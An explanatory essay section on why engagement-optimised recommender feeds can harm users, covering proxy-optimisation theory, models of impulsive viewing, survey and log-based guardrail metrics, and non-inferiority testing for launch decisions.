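In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study when leaving something out of an objective is disastrous. In their model, the world has several attributes that people care about, and more of each is better. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so once that resource is used up, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The system's objective is a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the system raises this proxy step by step as far as possible.

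If this process settles, every attribute the metric omits ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute the metric includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster if the floor is high. The main theorem concerns low floors, and it assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable (formally, for any given level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set). This typically holds because of diminishing returns. For example, the more revenue a platform already has, the less utility another unit adds. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however bad, full optimisation of the proxy ends at or below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.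 This is true of every proxy that rises with the attributes it counts and omits at least one, whatever the method of optimisation. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this outcome.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table applies these rules to starting values chosen for illustration.

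| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility at first, because the starting feed had so little revenue and engagement, but then lowers it to 14.1, below its starting value of 16. The loss is limited because the constraint uses squares. Pushing diversity below zero would use up the resource instead of freeing it, so the decline stops there. Utility can fall without limit only if an omitted attribute can keep falling and each fall keeps freeing something that raises the proxy.

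Real feeds meet that requirement for some harms but not others. The loss of diversity is limited, because a feed can't cover fewer than one topic. An hour of watching can replace an hour of sleep, and a person can lose a lot of sleep this way. Clips so unpleasant that viewers leave don't increase watch time, so optimising for watch time removes them.

The model also assumes that optimisation runs to completion. Real platforms miss small effects in their tests, lose advertisers over some material and include penalties in the ranking score. The theorem describes the end state but not how fast platforms approach it, so it doesn't estimate the damage that current feeds have done.

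One of the paper's two remedies is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the system raises the proxy, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. A guardrail metric works on the same principle, but it protects only the attributes that someone has thought to measure, and the theorem applies equally to those that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. If the system can waste resources freely, the best guaranteed result is zero gain, which comes from switching it off at once. If it wastes nothing, people can do better by having the proxy count the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, and updating that list before it goes out of date. At the start of the table, these are revenue and engagement quality. When all four attributes are at 5, they matter equally and it is best to stop.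 In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state.

Whoever revises the proxy has to see all four attributes in time, including well-being, which is the hardest to measure. The guarantee requires that the system change the world slowly compared with how fast people react. A company that launches changes every week but learns about well-being only after six months does not meet this condition. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places the paper among works on limiting the power of optimisation itself. On a platform, that could mean accepting fewer or smaller increases in the metric.

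### Users in two minds

Engagement can mislead even a platform with no interest in revenue. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform that only wants to make its users happy and infers what they want from what they do. They compare it to a party host who kindly refills the bowl of crisps a guest has emptied, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

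In their model each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and value means value to the reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side takes another with probability m, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. (Their symbol is p, which here stands for the sensational share.) Otherwise the reflective side decides. After each item there is a probability q that the person still has a use for more. While that lasts, an item is worth v on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. The time each item takes would have been worth W elsewhere. For someone who opens the app, this gives:

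expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

The terms with q cover the items the person wanted. The terms with m cover the items they watched after they would have preferred to stop, each of which counts as a loss of W.

If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the person wants five items on average. With m = 0, they view five and gain 10. With m = 0.8, they view nine and gain 6. With m = 10/11, they view fifteen and gain nothing. If m were any higher, a visit would leave them worse off, so their reflective side would keep them from opening the app. A platform that kept raising moreishness would therefore see sessions keep lengthening until the user abruptly quit, and engagement would peak at the setting where the user gains nothing.

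A platform cannot tell from session length which kind of content produced it. With m = 0 and q = 8/9, people also view nine items on average, but they gain 18 instead of 6. Average sessions are equally long whether a platform has made its content worth more of people's time or made it harder for them to stop.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engaging content is not necessarily bad. If moreish items are also sufficiently more enjoyable, value peaks at a moderate level of moreishness, much as it does at p = 0.25 in the one-dial feed. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. Besides moreishness, the only other cause they find for engagement and value diverging is content that holds people's interest for longer but gives them less value per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where a short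 one would have done.

The model optimistically assumes that a user's reflective side correctly forecasts the value of a visit and stays away when it is negative, so nobody ends up below zero on average. But a notification or a link from a friend can bring people in before they have made that forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues treat videos embedded elsewhere as visits that the reflective side had no chance to refuse. Real users can therefore end up worse off than if the service did not exist.

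They also assume that the content stays equally moreish throughout a session and that past viewing does not change the user. Both assumptions can fail, since TikTok's feed filled with mental-health videos when test accounts lingered on them, and users form habits. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents a later model in which the same person can arrive with different intentions on different occasions, but the reflective side still decides whether to engage and the impulsive side decides for how long. Both models count only the reflective side's benefit, which is a moral choice. Someone who values an hour of idle amusement for its own sake will find less wrong with a long session.

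### What retention shows about value

The best evidence for engagement ranking is that it retains more users in the long run than chronological feeds do. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, calls this gain substantial and consistent. If the ranking mostly showed people things they regretted, we would expect at least some of them to leave.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this argument, because in it the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app. They suggest tracking the number of visitors as well as the length of visits. Suppose a change makes the average session 20 per cent longer but drives away 10 per cent of visitors. Total viewing still rises by 8 per cent, and the drop in visitors is the only sign that the service has become harder to leave and less worth opening.

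Retention also falls when users are disappointed. Cunningham notes that the most engaging posts are often clickbait, scams or misinformation, and that platforms have raised retention further by combining predictions of engagement with predictions of quality. A company that cares about retention therefore has its own reason to remove some of what engagement ranking promotes. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that modest relabelling of signals that showed users were merely tolerating recommendations improved retention and reduced users' wasted effort. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) shows that, in theory, optimising engagement signals can leave users much worse off, but a sufficiently patient platform can achieve nearly the best engagement and nearly the best value for users together. It does this by starting with a mix of popular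 and niche items and learning what each person likes.

Still, a return visit shows at most that the person expects using the service to be better than not using it. At p = 0.9 the one-dial feed is worth 2.8 points, a quarter of its peak, and a sensible user would still open it. Beating a chronological feed doesn't prove much either, since that feed may be a weak competitor. The one-dial feed is worth 10.8 points at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.4, although people watch for six minutes longer at p = 0.4.

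According to Cunningham, nudity, hate speech and partisan speech typically raise retention, and platforms that surveyed their users have often been disappointed to find them fairly positive about such content. Surveys may therefore not solve the problem of harmful content in the way some critics expect. Retention is also limited as evidence, because the return visits of people who enjoy hate speech do not reflect the harm to the people it targets.

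Engineers have begun to optimise retention directly. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, treat a user's return as an overall estimate of satisfaction with the previous session and assign credit for it to the individual items shown. Once retention is a target, Goodhart's law applies to it too. Reminders and streaks can bring people back whether or not the last visit was worth their time, so a rise in retention is better evidence of value when both groups in an A/B test received the same notifications.

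## Choosing guardrail metrics

Retention cannot be a platform's only check on engagement, because someone who gets little from each visit may still come back. The platform also has to track measures closer to harm, such as survey answers, "not interested" taps and the number of teenagers still watching at two in the morning. These are all proxies, so optimisation can make them less reliable, as it does with engagement.

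### Five tests for a guardrail

A guardrail metric is valid if it worsens when users are worse off and holds steady when they are not. It is sensitive if a launch that does a realistic amount of damage moves it by more than chance would. Its result has to arrive before the team decides. It should resist gaming by users, creators and the team whose launch depends on it. The platform should also be able to measure it separately for small groups such as minors. Suppose that 13- to 15-year-olds make up 3 per cent of users, and a launch raises the share of them who see self-harm from 8 to 12 per cent. That adds only 0.12 percentage points to the figure for all users, which a team could easily mistake for noise.

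Few metrics pass all five. General well-being is probably the most valid thing a platform could protect, but it barely responds to single launches. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the industry's experience from a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, universities and an institute, including former staff of an eighth platform. Much of the public evidence it cites comes from leaked Facebook documents. Ranking changes typically moved well-being, polarisation and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between users who had a new ranking and a holdout group kept off it for six months.

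Cunningham and colleagues warn that such results do not prove that platforms have no effect on well-being, but the results do show that a team that rejected changes only when well-being fell would approve nearly all of them. Narrower measures are more sensitive. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative comparison with other people fell by 2 per cent, while well-being did not change. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but would find it hard to raise teenagers' general well-being.

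### Asking users

In an item-level survey, a platform asks a random sample of viewers a question such as "Was this video worth your time?" straight after a video. This detects videos that people watch and regret, which watch time counts as successes. It misses harm to third parties and harm that builds up across videos, since a viewer may find each of eighty clips in an evening worth a minute. The answers arrive the same day, but each user gives very few. By 2024, five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys.

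The wording of survey questions matters a good deal. Participants reported that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube therefore offered mostly flattering options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", to spread out the answers. Participants also got different results when they asked whether a post made the reader angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry.

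Users cannot easily rig an item survey, because the platform picks who answers, but a team can rig it by trying different wordings until one favours its launch. The wording should therefore stay fixed throughout a test. The team should also count real answers rather than a model's predictions of them. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, and if the ranking already uses those predictions, a guardrail based on them will repeat the ranking's mistakes.

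A survey of recent bad experiences asks users about a period rather than about one video. Instagram (2024), an internal presentation that became public in a court case, describes a survey of this kind from the summer of 2021. The survey covered 22 problems, including bullying, unwanted nudity, self-harm and feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts. Each respondent was asked about five of them, chosen at random, and could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". In *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate puts the number of users asked at almost 240,000.

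Such a survey can detect harm that breaks no rule. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4 per cent of girls had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of others' posts, compared with 14.6 per cent of boys. The survey misses harm that people forget or don't recognise. It also counts harm from parts of the app outside the feed. Of the unwanted sexual advances reported, 68.6 per cent came through direct messages, where changing the feed ranking would do little. Instagram asked a follow-up question about where each experience had happened, and a feed team needs those answers to use the survey.

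If a survey asks about the past seven days, the platform has to wait at least a week after launching a new feed before the answers describe it. The analysis can take longer. Instagram had collected its answers by 8 July and began analysing them in September. A platform that wants to use the survey in launch decisions has to automate the analysis.

Instagram gave the survey both to users of the normal product and to a holdout, with enough people to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users of the normal product reported less disturbing violence and less trouble posting than the holdout, but more worry about their data. If no team was working on a problem that half-year, however, only users of the normal product got the question, so Instagram had no holdout answers to compare with theirs. This was a serious gap, because guardrails exist to detect side effects, and these are most likely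 to go unnoticed when no team is working on the problem.

Outside surveys provide a check on the platform's own figures. The British regulator Ofcom tracks the harmful content that children aged 8 to 17 remember seeing, and the charity Molly Rose Foundation (2026) surveyed 1,825 pupils in 21 British schools. Such surveys cannot isolate the effect of a single launch, and usually cannot isolate the effect of the ranking. They can also miss small changes. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points for American teenagers as a whole, and the margin for any subgroup is wider.

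### Who answers the survey

In a deposition, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". The Straits Times' *Nearly 1 in 5 young teens on Instagram* quotes the remark in its report on the 2021 survey's finding about unwanted nudity. One good reason for his complaint is that people who have had a bad week may be more willing to answer.

Suppose that 8 per cent of users had a bad experience and that they answer twice as often as others. Of 1,000 people invited, 80 had the experience and 920 did not. If 20 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second reply, the platform gets 16 answers from the first and 92 from the second. The survey then shows 16/108, or 14.8 per cent. In general:

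survey rate = rb / (rb + 1 − b)

Here b is the true share of users who had a bad experience, and r is their response rate divided by everyone else's. In Instagram's survey, 8 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had seen someone self-harm or threaten to. If r is 2, the formula gives a true figure of about 4.2 per cent. But r could also be below 1, for example if upset users have stopped opening the app, and then the survey rate would be too low. We can't tell from the survey answers alone whether r is above or below 1.

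If r is the same in both test groups, the group with more bad experiences will still have the higher survey rate, apart from chance, but the size of the gap will be wrong. With r = 2, a true rise of one point, from 8 to 9 per cent, appears as a rise of 1.7 points, from 14.8 to 16.5 per cent. The team has to allow for this when it sets its non-inferiority margin. The ratio of the two groups' odds (people with a bad experience divided by people without) is unaffected, because r multiplies the odds in both groups and cancels out.

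The comparison fails when the launch changes who answers. Suppose the new ranking raises the true rate from 8 to 10 per cent but also drives some of the upset users off the app before the survey reaches them, so that r falls from 2 to 1.5. Of 1,000 people invited, 15 with a bad experience and 90 without one now reply. The survey rate is 14.3 per cent, slightly below the old ranking's 14.8, although a quarter more people had a bad experience. The problem would be hard to detect from the overall response rates, which are 10.8 per cent for the old ranking and 10.5 for the new one.

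To guard against this, the platform should draw its survey sample from everyone it assigned to each group at the start, and try to reach those who have since stopped opening the app. It should send both groups the same question at the same time and investigate even small differences in response rates. With those precautions, Mosseri's objection weakens a comparison with a holdout much less than it weakens the claim that one young teenager in five saw unwanted nudity.

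### Taps, reports and ratings

Hides and "not interested" taps arrive within seconds, need no survey, and identify posts that annoy people enough to act. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that only 1 or 2 per cent of users touch most controls, though more use the small X on each post. Still, when Facebook used these signals to predict what people would dislike and ranked posts accordingly, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

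A team could presumably improve this metric by hiding the button. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform raised the use of controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them. Low use also does not show that people are content. Only 0.72 per cent of people hid their like counts when they had to switch the option on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Tap counts are therefore comparable only between groups with the same buttons.

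Reports are rarer and usually concern something more serious, such as a threat or a scam. They arrive immediately, but many harmed users never send one. In Instagram's survey, the most common response to a bad experience was to block or mute the account, followed by closing the app. Some people report posts to silence an opponent, sometimes in organised groups. Platforms limit the damage by capping the weight of reports or by giving each user a trust score. Even without such campaigns, a fall in reports is hard to interpret, because users may have seen less harm or given up on reporting it.

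Quality ratings score an item without regard to who is watching. Paid raters apply written guidelines, or a model trained on their labels scores every item within moments. Ratings can expose misinformation and scams that viewers enjoy or believe, which surveys and taps don't reliably do. They miss anything that depends on the viewer. For example, a diet video that is harmless to most people may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Harassment classifiers also miss cases that depend on the history between two people.

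Creators can learn what a classifier penalises and avoid those features without making better videos, and a team can loosen the rating guidelines. The problem is worse if the same model ranks and evaluates the feed, because the items it overrates will be ranked highly and then evaluated favourably. It is safer to have people outside the ranking team rate a random sample of views. Raters need checking too, because even the best AI model in Saffari and Pierri's TikTok audit agreed poorly with human labels.

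In Afridaynews' *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a repost of a newspaper article, Bejar and Krieger recall that managers at Meta who had built careers on improving prevalence figures resisted the survey of bad experiences. (Prevalence is the share of views that go to rule-breaking items.) Meta denied rejecting the surveys and said it acted on both measures. A platform needs both, because a feed can contain very little that breaks the rules and still upset many users.

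### Repetition and night-time use

Average exposure hides the difference between a recommender that shows everyone an occasional distressing video and one that shows a few people little else. Suppose 100 users each watch 100 videos. The average is two self-harm videos per user whether everyone sees two or two people see 100 each and the rest see none. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorder content* (2025) describes some children as "repeatedly bombarded" with harmful content, and Jamie and colleagues' test accounts show how quickly a TikTok feed can fill with one subject when a user lingers on videos about it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content viewed by the most exposed 5 per cent of users, rather than average exposure.

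A repetition metric counts the users or sessions in which one sensitive theme exceeds a set share of consecutive videos. A platform can compute it from its logs, so it shows changes within hours and can cover every minor on the service without a survey. It depends on a classifier to recognise the theme, and it cannot distinguish supportive videos from despairing ones unless the classifier does. A team could game it by splitting "sadness" and "loneliness" into separate themes, or by inserting an unrelated video whenever a run approached the limit. Fixed theme definitions and longer measurement windows make these tricks harder.

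Night-time use is one of the few candidate metrics that don't depend on what the videos contain. A platform might count the minors who watch for more than half an hour between midnight and five in the morning, local time. This would include the student from the first section who failed an exam after nights of watching cooking videos, whom every content metric misses. It would also include a teenager on holiday and a phone still playing after its owner has fallen asleep, and it would stop counting anyone who moved to another app. The count starts to change on the first night, though a new habit may take weeks to form.

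Cunningham and colleagues do not discuss night-time use, and a platform would have to check its validity as a metric, for instance by asking a sample of night-time users how they slept. Teams can also change night-time use without changing the ranking. Instagram's accounts for teenagers mute notifications overnight by default, according to Ipsos' *Meta US Parents Survey* (2025). Muting does nothing for someone who is already scrolling at midnight, but it may well prevent some late sessions, so a ranking test needs the same notification settings in both groups.

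### Retention, and a question that predicts it

Long-run retention detects disappointment that builds up slowly, but it can take years. In its "minimal integrity holdout", Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4 per cent more impressions, but after two years they were less active. A team that used one month's activity as its guardrail would have approved the removal of protections against clickbait. YouTube saw a faster reversal when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above the holdout group's.

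Ravi Iyer, another co-author of the workshop paper and a former Meta employee, tells Hendrix how hard it is to persuade colleagues to accept a loss now for a benefit in two years. Retention is also hard to trace to its causes. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which describes an experiment on 24 million users, calls the behavioural data behind such models very noisy. Liu and colleagues note that the link between a return visit and the items in the previous session is uncertain. Teams can also raise retention with reminders and streaks.

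A survey question that predicted retention would be much quicker. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop said that their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) have since published some from Meta in *Retentive Relevance*. Their question asks viewers how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared them with answers to two other questions, about whether the video was worth the viewer's time and whether it matched the viewer's interests.

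The validation began with interviews, in which seven of eight participants reliably told the new question apart from the other two. In the main data, its answers correlated with "worth your time" at 0.63 and with "match your interests" at 0.58, so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable. The surveys appeared at random, even after skipped videos, so they did not cover only videos that people chose to watch. The team then reweighted the answers so that respondents resembled other users in age, region and activity. This does not correct for the bias in the worked example, where people answer because of how the video made them feel.

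Next, the team predicted whether each user would return the following day, defining a return as watching more than a minimal amount of recommended video. The baseline model used 28 days of behaviour, same-day activity and background data. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Information in the model | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 73.0% |
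| Baseline and "return for more like this?" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Baseline and "worth your time?" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Baseline and "match your interests?" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. For the online test, the team used predicted answers to that question to adjust the ranking and ran the new version for 14 days. The study labels the resulting changes both as per cent and as percentage points. Reported content fell by 1.36, negative feedback by 1.527 and "not interested" taps by 2.6. Sessions per user rose by 0.030 (± 0.026), which is three extra sessions in every 10,000 if the figures are per cent. The study reports only the metrics that changed significantly, so readers cannot tell how many others the team checked.

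The first version of the study presented the question as a measure of long-term intentions. The 2026 conference version, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues' *Retentive Relevance*, keeps "long-term user value" in its title but acknowledges that next-day predictions and a 14-day test do not establish longer-run value to users. The study is good evidence that people can predict whether they will return the next day. The question is therefore a promising early substitute for retention but, like retention, it does not show whether people want to return. Someone who expects to be scrolling again at one in the morning, and wishes otherwise, should truthfully answer "very likely".

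"Worth your time" may therefore be the better guardrail even though it added nothing to the prediction. A platform already knows who comes back, but it needs a guardrail to learn whether they were glad they did. The result could also mean that people say yes to the question too easily, as the workshop participants complained, so the low end of its scale deserves the most attention.

### A sample set for a short-video feed

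The set below combines metrics with different weaknesses. The limits are starting points that a platform should adjust to its own data. Each row also needs a margin before the test begins.

| Guardrail | When to read it | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of randomly sampled videos that viewers call "barely" or "not at all" worth their time | During a two-week launch test | Detects videos that people watch and regret |
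| Share of users who say the feed upset them in the past seven days, with separate questions on self-harm, violence and unwanted nudity | From the second week of a launch test | Detects experiences that classifiers miss, and leaves out private messages |
| Share of users with more than 10 videos on self-harm, eating disorders or despair in any 30 in a row | Daily during a launch test | Detects the few feeds that one theme has filled |
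| Share of minors who watch for more than 30 minutes between midnight and five | During a launch test and in a long holdout | Detects overuse of harmless videos |
| Share of views that go to videos independent raters judge misleading or dangerous | During a launch test | Detects harm that viewers enjoy or do not notice |
| Share of users who still visit each month, with the same notifications in both groups | In a holdout of at least 12 months, the minimum that Moehring and colleagues recommend | Detects disappointment that builds up slowly |

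Hides and reports are not among the guardrails because their counts depend heavily on the design of the buttons and on a small minority of users. They work well as alarms, since a sudden jump on the first day is a reason to stop a test and look at what people are hiding. The platform should measure general well-being in the year-long holdout and not expect the result to decide a launch.

The second and third rows need separate figures for users aged 13 to 15 and 16 to 17. The third comes from logs, which cover every account, but the second comes from the survey, which must oversample teenagers. The survey should also ask for their age at the start. In 2021 Instagram knew the age of only 67.5 per cent of respondents, because the others had quit before reaching that question. People who reported a bad experience had to answer a series of follow-up questions first, so they are probably overrepresented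 among the respondents whose age is unknown.

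## Testing a change against its guardrails

Guardrails cannot stop a launch until the team has decided how much worsening it will tolerate and how it will check for it. The team should decide both before the test starts. Rydberg (2026), writing for Spotify in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, warns that people who wait for the results before defining a regression will "find a way to explain away every one". The team first writes down the success metric, the guardrails, a non-inferiority margin for each guardrail (the most worsening it will accept), and the rule for turning the results into a decision. It then works out how many people the test needs, runs the test for the planned time and applies the rule as written. After a launch, it keeps a holdout group on the old version.

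### Why "no significant harm" proves little

Suppose again that a team wants to raise the weight on replies from 5 to 6. In the past week, 8 per cent of users report an upsetting experience, and the new weight would raise this to 8.5 per cent. On a platform with 100 million users, that is half a million more people. The team surveys 10,000 people in each group and runs the usual significance test, which detects harm only if the gap between the groups is larger than chance would easily produce. With this many answers, that means a gap of more than about 0.63 percentage points. A true rise of 0.5 points produces a gap that large only a little over a third of the time, and the rest of the time the team reports "no significant harm" and launches.

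With 1,000 answers in each group, the team would miss the harm about nine times in ten. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical studies, points out that testing fewer participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the groups more alike. A team that wants to launch therefore has an incentive to run a small test.

### Reversing the burden of proof

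In the usual test, the team assumes the change is harmless and launches it unless the data contradict that. A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption, so the team launches only if the data contradict the hypothesis that the change worsens the guardrail by at least the margin. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, describes this as the difference between finding no evidence of harm and finding evidence of no harm beyond a set tolerance. When data are scarce, a harmful change will usually pass the first test and fail the second.

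To apply the test, the team calculates an upper limit for the harm:

upper limit = observed rise + 1.645 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. The change passes if the upper limit is below the margin. The factor 1.645 sets the one-sided error rate at 5 per cent, so a change that worsens the guardrail by exactly the margin passes one time in twenty. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors instead of adding them gives a lower limit, and the harm is significant under the usual test if this limit is above zero. The results below are invented and use a starting rate of 8 per cent and a margin of 0.2 percentage points.

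| Answers in each group | Observed rise (points) | Lower to upper limit | Usual test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | −0.53 to 0.73 | No significant harm | Fails |
| 227,500 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | No significant harm | Fails |
| 227,500 | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.16 | No significant harm | Passes |
| 2,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.19 | Significant harm | Passes |

A failed non-inferiority test does not show that the change is harmful. With 10,000 answers, the data are consistent with either a large improvement or a large deterioration. With 2 million answers, the test is precise enough to show that the change harms people and that the harm is smaller than the margin. Whether to launch then depends on how the team chose the margin of 0.2.

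Choosing the margin means judging how much harm to accept. On the platform with 100 million users, a margin of 0.2 points allows up to 200,000 more people to have an upsetting week. Medicine usually accepts wider margins. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a typical margin of 8 percentage points, and the median margin was 20 per cent of the comparison group's rate. For the platform, 0.2 points is only 2.5 per cent of the 8 per cent rate. But a patient who accepts a slightly less effective drug may get fewer side effects, whereas when a feed upsets more people and holds attention for longer, much of the benefit goes to the company. That is a reason for a tighter margin. Trial designers have also begun to consult the people at risk. According to *Non-Inferiority Trials*, the share of trials that justified the margin partly by patients' values rose from 0.3 per cent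 in 2014 to 20.7 per cent in 2019. A platform could likewise ask teenagers and parents how much worsening they would accept.

### How many answers the test needs

The power of a non-inferiority test is the chance that a change with no effect on the guardrail passes. For equal groups, the number of answers needed in each is approximately:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

Here p is the starting rate, d is the margin, and 0.842 is the value that gives 80 per cent power. With p = 0.08 and d = 0.002, n is about 227,500. If users answer 2 per cent of the surveys they see, the platform has to show 11.4 million surveys in each group. That is nearly fifty times the number of people Instagram asked in its 2021 survey.

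| Margin (percentage points) | Answers in each group | Surveys shown in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9,100 | 455,000 |
| 0.5 | 36,400 | 1.8 million |
| 0.2 | 227,500 | 11.4 million |
| 0.1 | 910,100 | 45.5 million |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed, so a team short of data will be tempted to widen the margin. According to *Through the looking glass*, the European Medicines Agency warns drug researchers against this. A better response is to adjust for users' pre-test behaviour, which Rydberg reports can cut the required sample by about half. This works when past behaviour predicts the metric, so it should help more with watch time than with a survey question that most people answer once.

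### Rare harms and small groups

Rare harms need far more answers to test at the same relative margin. Suppose that 0.08 per cent of users, or 8 in 10,000, see a post encouraging self-harm in a week. The earlier relative margin of 2.5 per cent would need about 24.7 million answers in each group. A margin of 0.2 points would need only about 2,500, but it would let the rate more than triple, from 0.08 to 0.28 per cent. A margin in percentage points that looks strict for a common harm can therefore be nearly worthless for a rare one.

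Some groups of users are too small to test with the intended margin. If 3 per cent of the 100 million users are aged 13 to 15, a test can put at most 1.5 million of them in each of its two groups. If each user is surveyed once and 2 per cent answer, each group gives 30,000 answers. At a starting rate of 8 per cent, that allows a margin of 0.55 points, nearly three times the intended one. *A Bayesian framework to evaluate non-inferiority in randomized controlled trials* notes that researchers who study uncommon diseases have the same difficulty. A platform can run the test for longer or persuade more teenagers to answer. If neither is enough, it should state that it can rule out only rises of 0.55 points or more, not that teenagers are unaffected.

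Metrics from logs help here because they do not depend on survey replies. Suppose that one distressing theme fills the feeds of 0.5 per cent of minors, and the platform will tolerate a relative rise of 10 per cent in that share. To rule out a larger rise, it needs about 246,000 accounts in each group, which a large platform has. The repetition metric is therefore a practical guardrail for minors even where a survey with a tight margin is not feasible.

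### Several guardrails at once

Each additional guardrail gives a harmless change another chance to fail. If five guardrails are statistically independent and each test has 80 per cent power, the chance that a harmless change passes all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. With ten guardrails it is 11 per cent. A company that required changes to pass every guardrail would therefore reject most of its harmless changes, and its teams would soon ask for fewer guardrails.

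*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) derives a correction. To keep the false-rejection risk for the whole decision to at most β with G guardrails, the team should design every test for a power of 1 − β/(G + 1). The extra 1 covers the success metrics. With β = 0.2 and five guardrails, the required power is 96.7 per cent. In the example above, this raises the number of answers needed in each group from 227,500 to about 445,000.

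Guardrails do not need the stricter error rate that analysts often use when they test several metrics. A change that breaches one margin has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that test, and it must pass all the others too, so extra guardrails can only make a wrongful launch less likely. A gain on any one success metric is enough, however, so with S success metrics, each needs an error rate of 5 per cent divided by S.

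Schultzberg and colleagues checked this in a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails. When the guardrails were independent and the tests had no power correction, a beneficial and harmless change passed all five in 33 per cent of runs. With the correction, it passed them in 87 per cent. When the guardrails were almost perfectly correlated, it passed in 77 per cent of runs even without the correction. Real guardrails probably fall between these extremes, so a platform that applies the correction often has to collect more data than it needs.

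### Spotify's decision rule

The rule that Schultzberg and colleagues set out for Spotify is to ship a change only if it meets four conditions:

1. At least one success metric improves significantly.
2. Every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test.
3. No success metric, guardrail or other monitored metric gets significantly worse.
4. No check on the quality of the experiment fails.

The third condition would block the change in the last row of the earlier table, where a test with 2 million answers showed a small harm. Schultzberg and colleagues include it partly to protect against needlessly wide margins. The fourth condition includes checking that the groups are the planned size. For example, if the new feed crashes on old phones before the system records the user, those people are missing from one group and the comparison is no longer fair.

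A team also has to decide when to look at the results. In the simulation, the analysts checked for deterioration up to ten times during the experiment, using a method that corrects for repeated checking, but read the non-inferiority tests only once, at the end. This is sensible, because a platform should stop a seriously harmful test early but should not keep checking until a guardrail happens to pass. False alarms will still occur. Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* estimates one every other rollout when a team monitors ten metrics at a 5 per cent error rate, and suggests a stricter threshold for automatic reversals than for human review.

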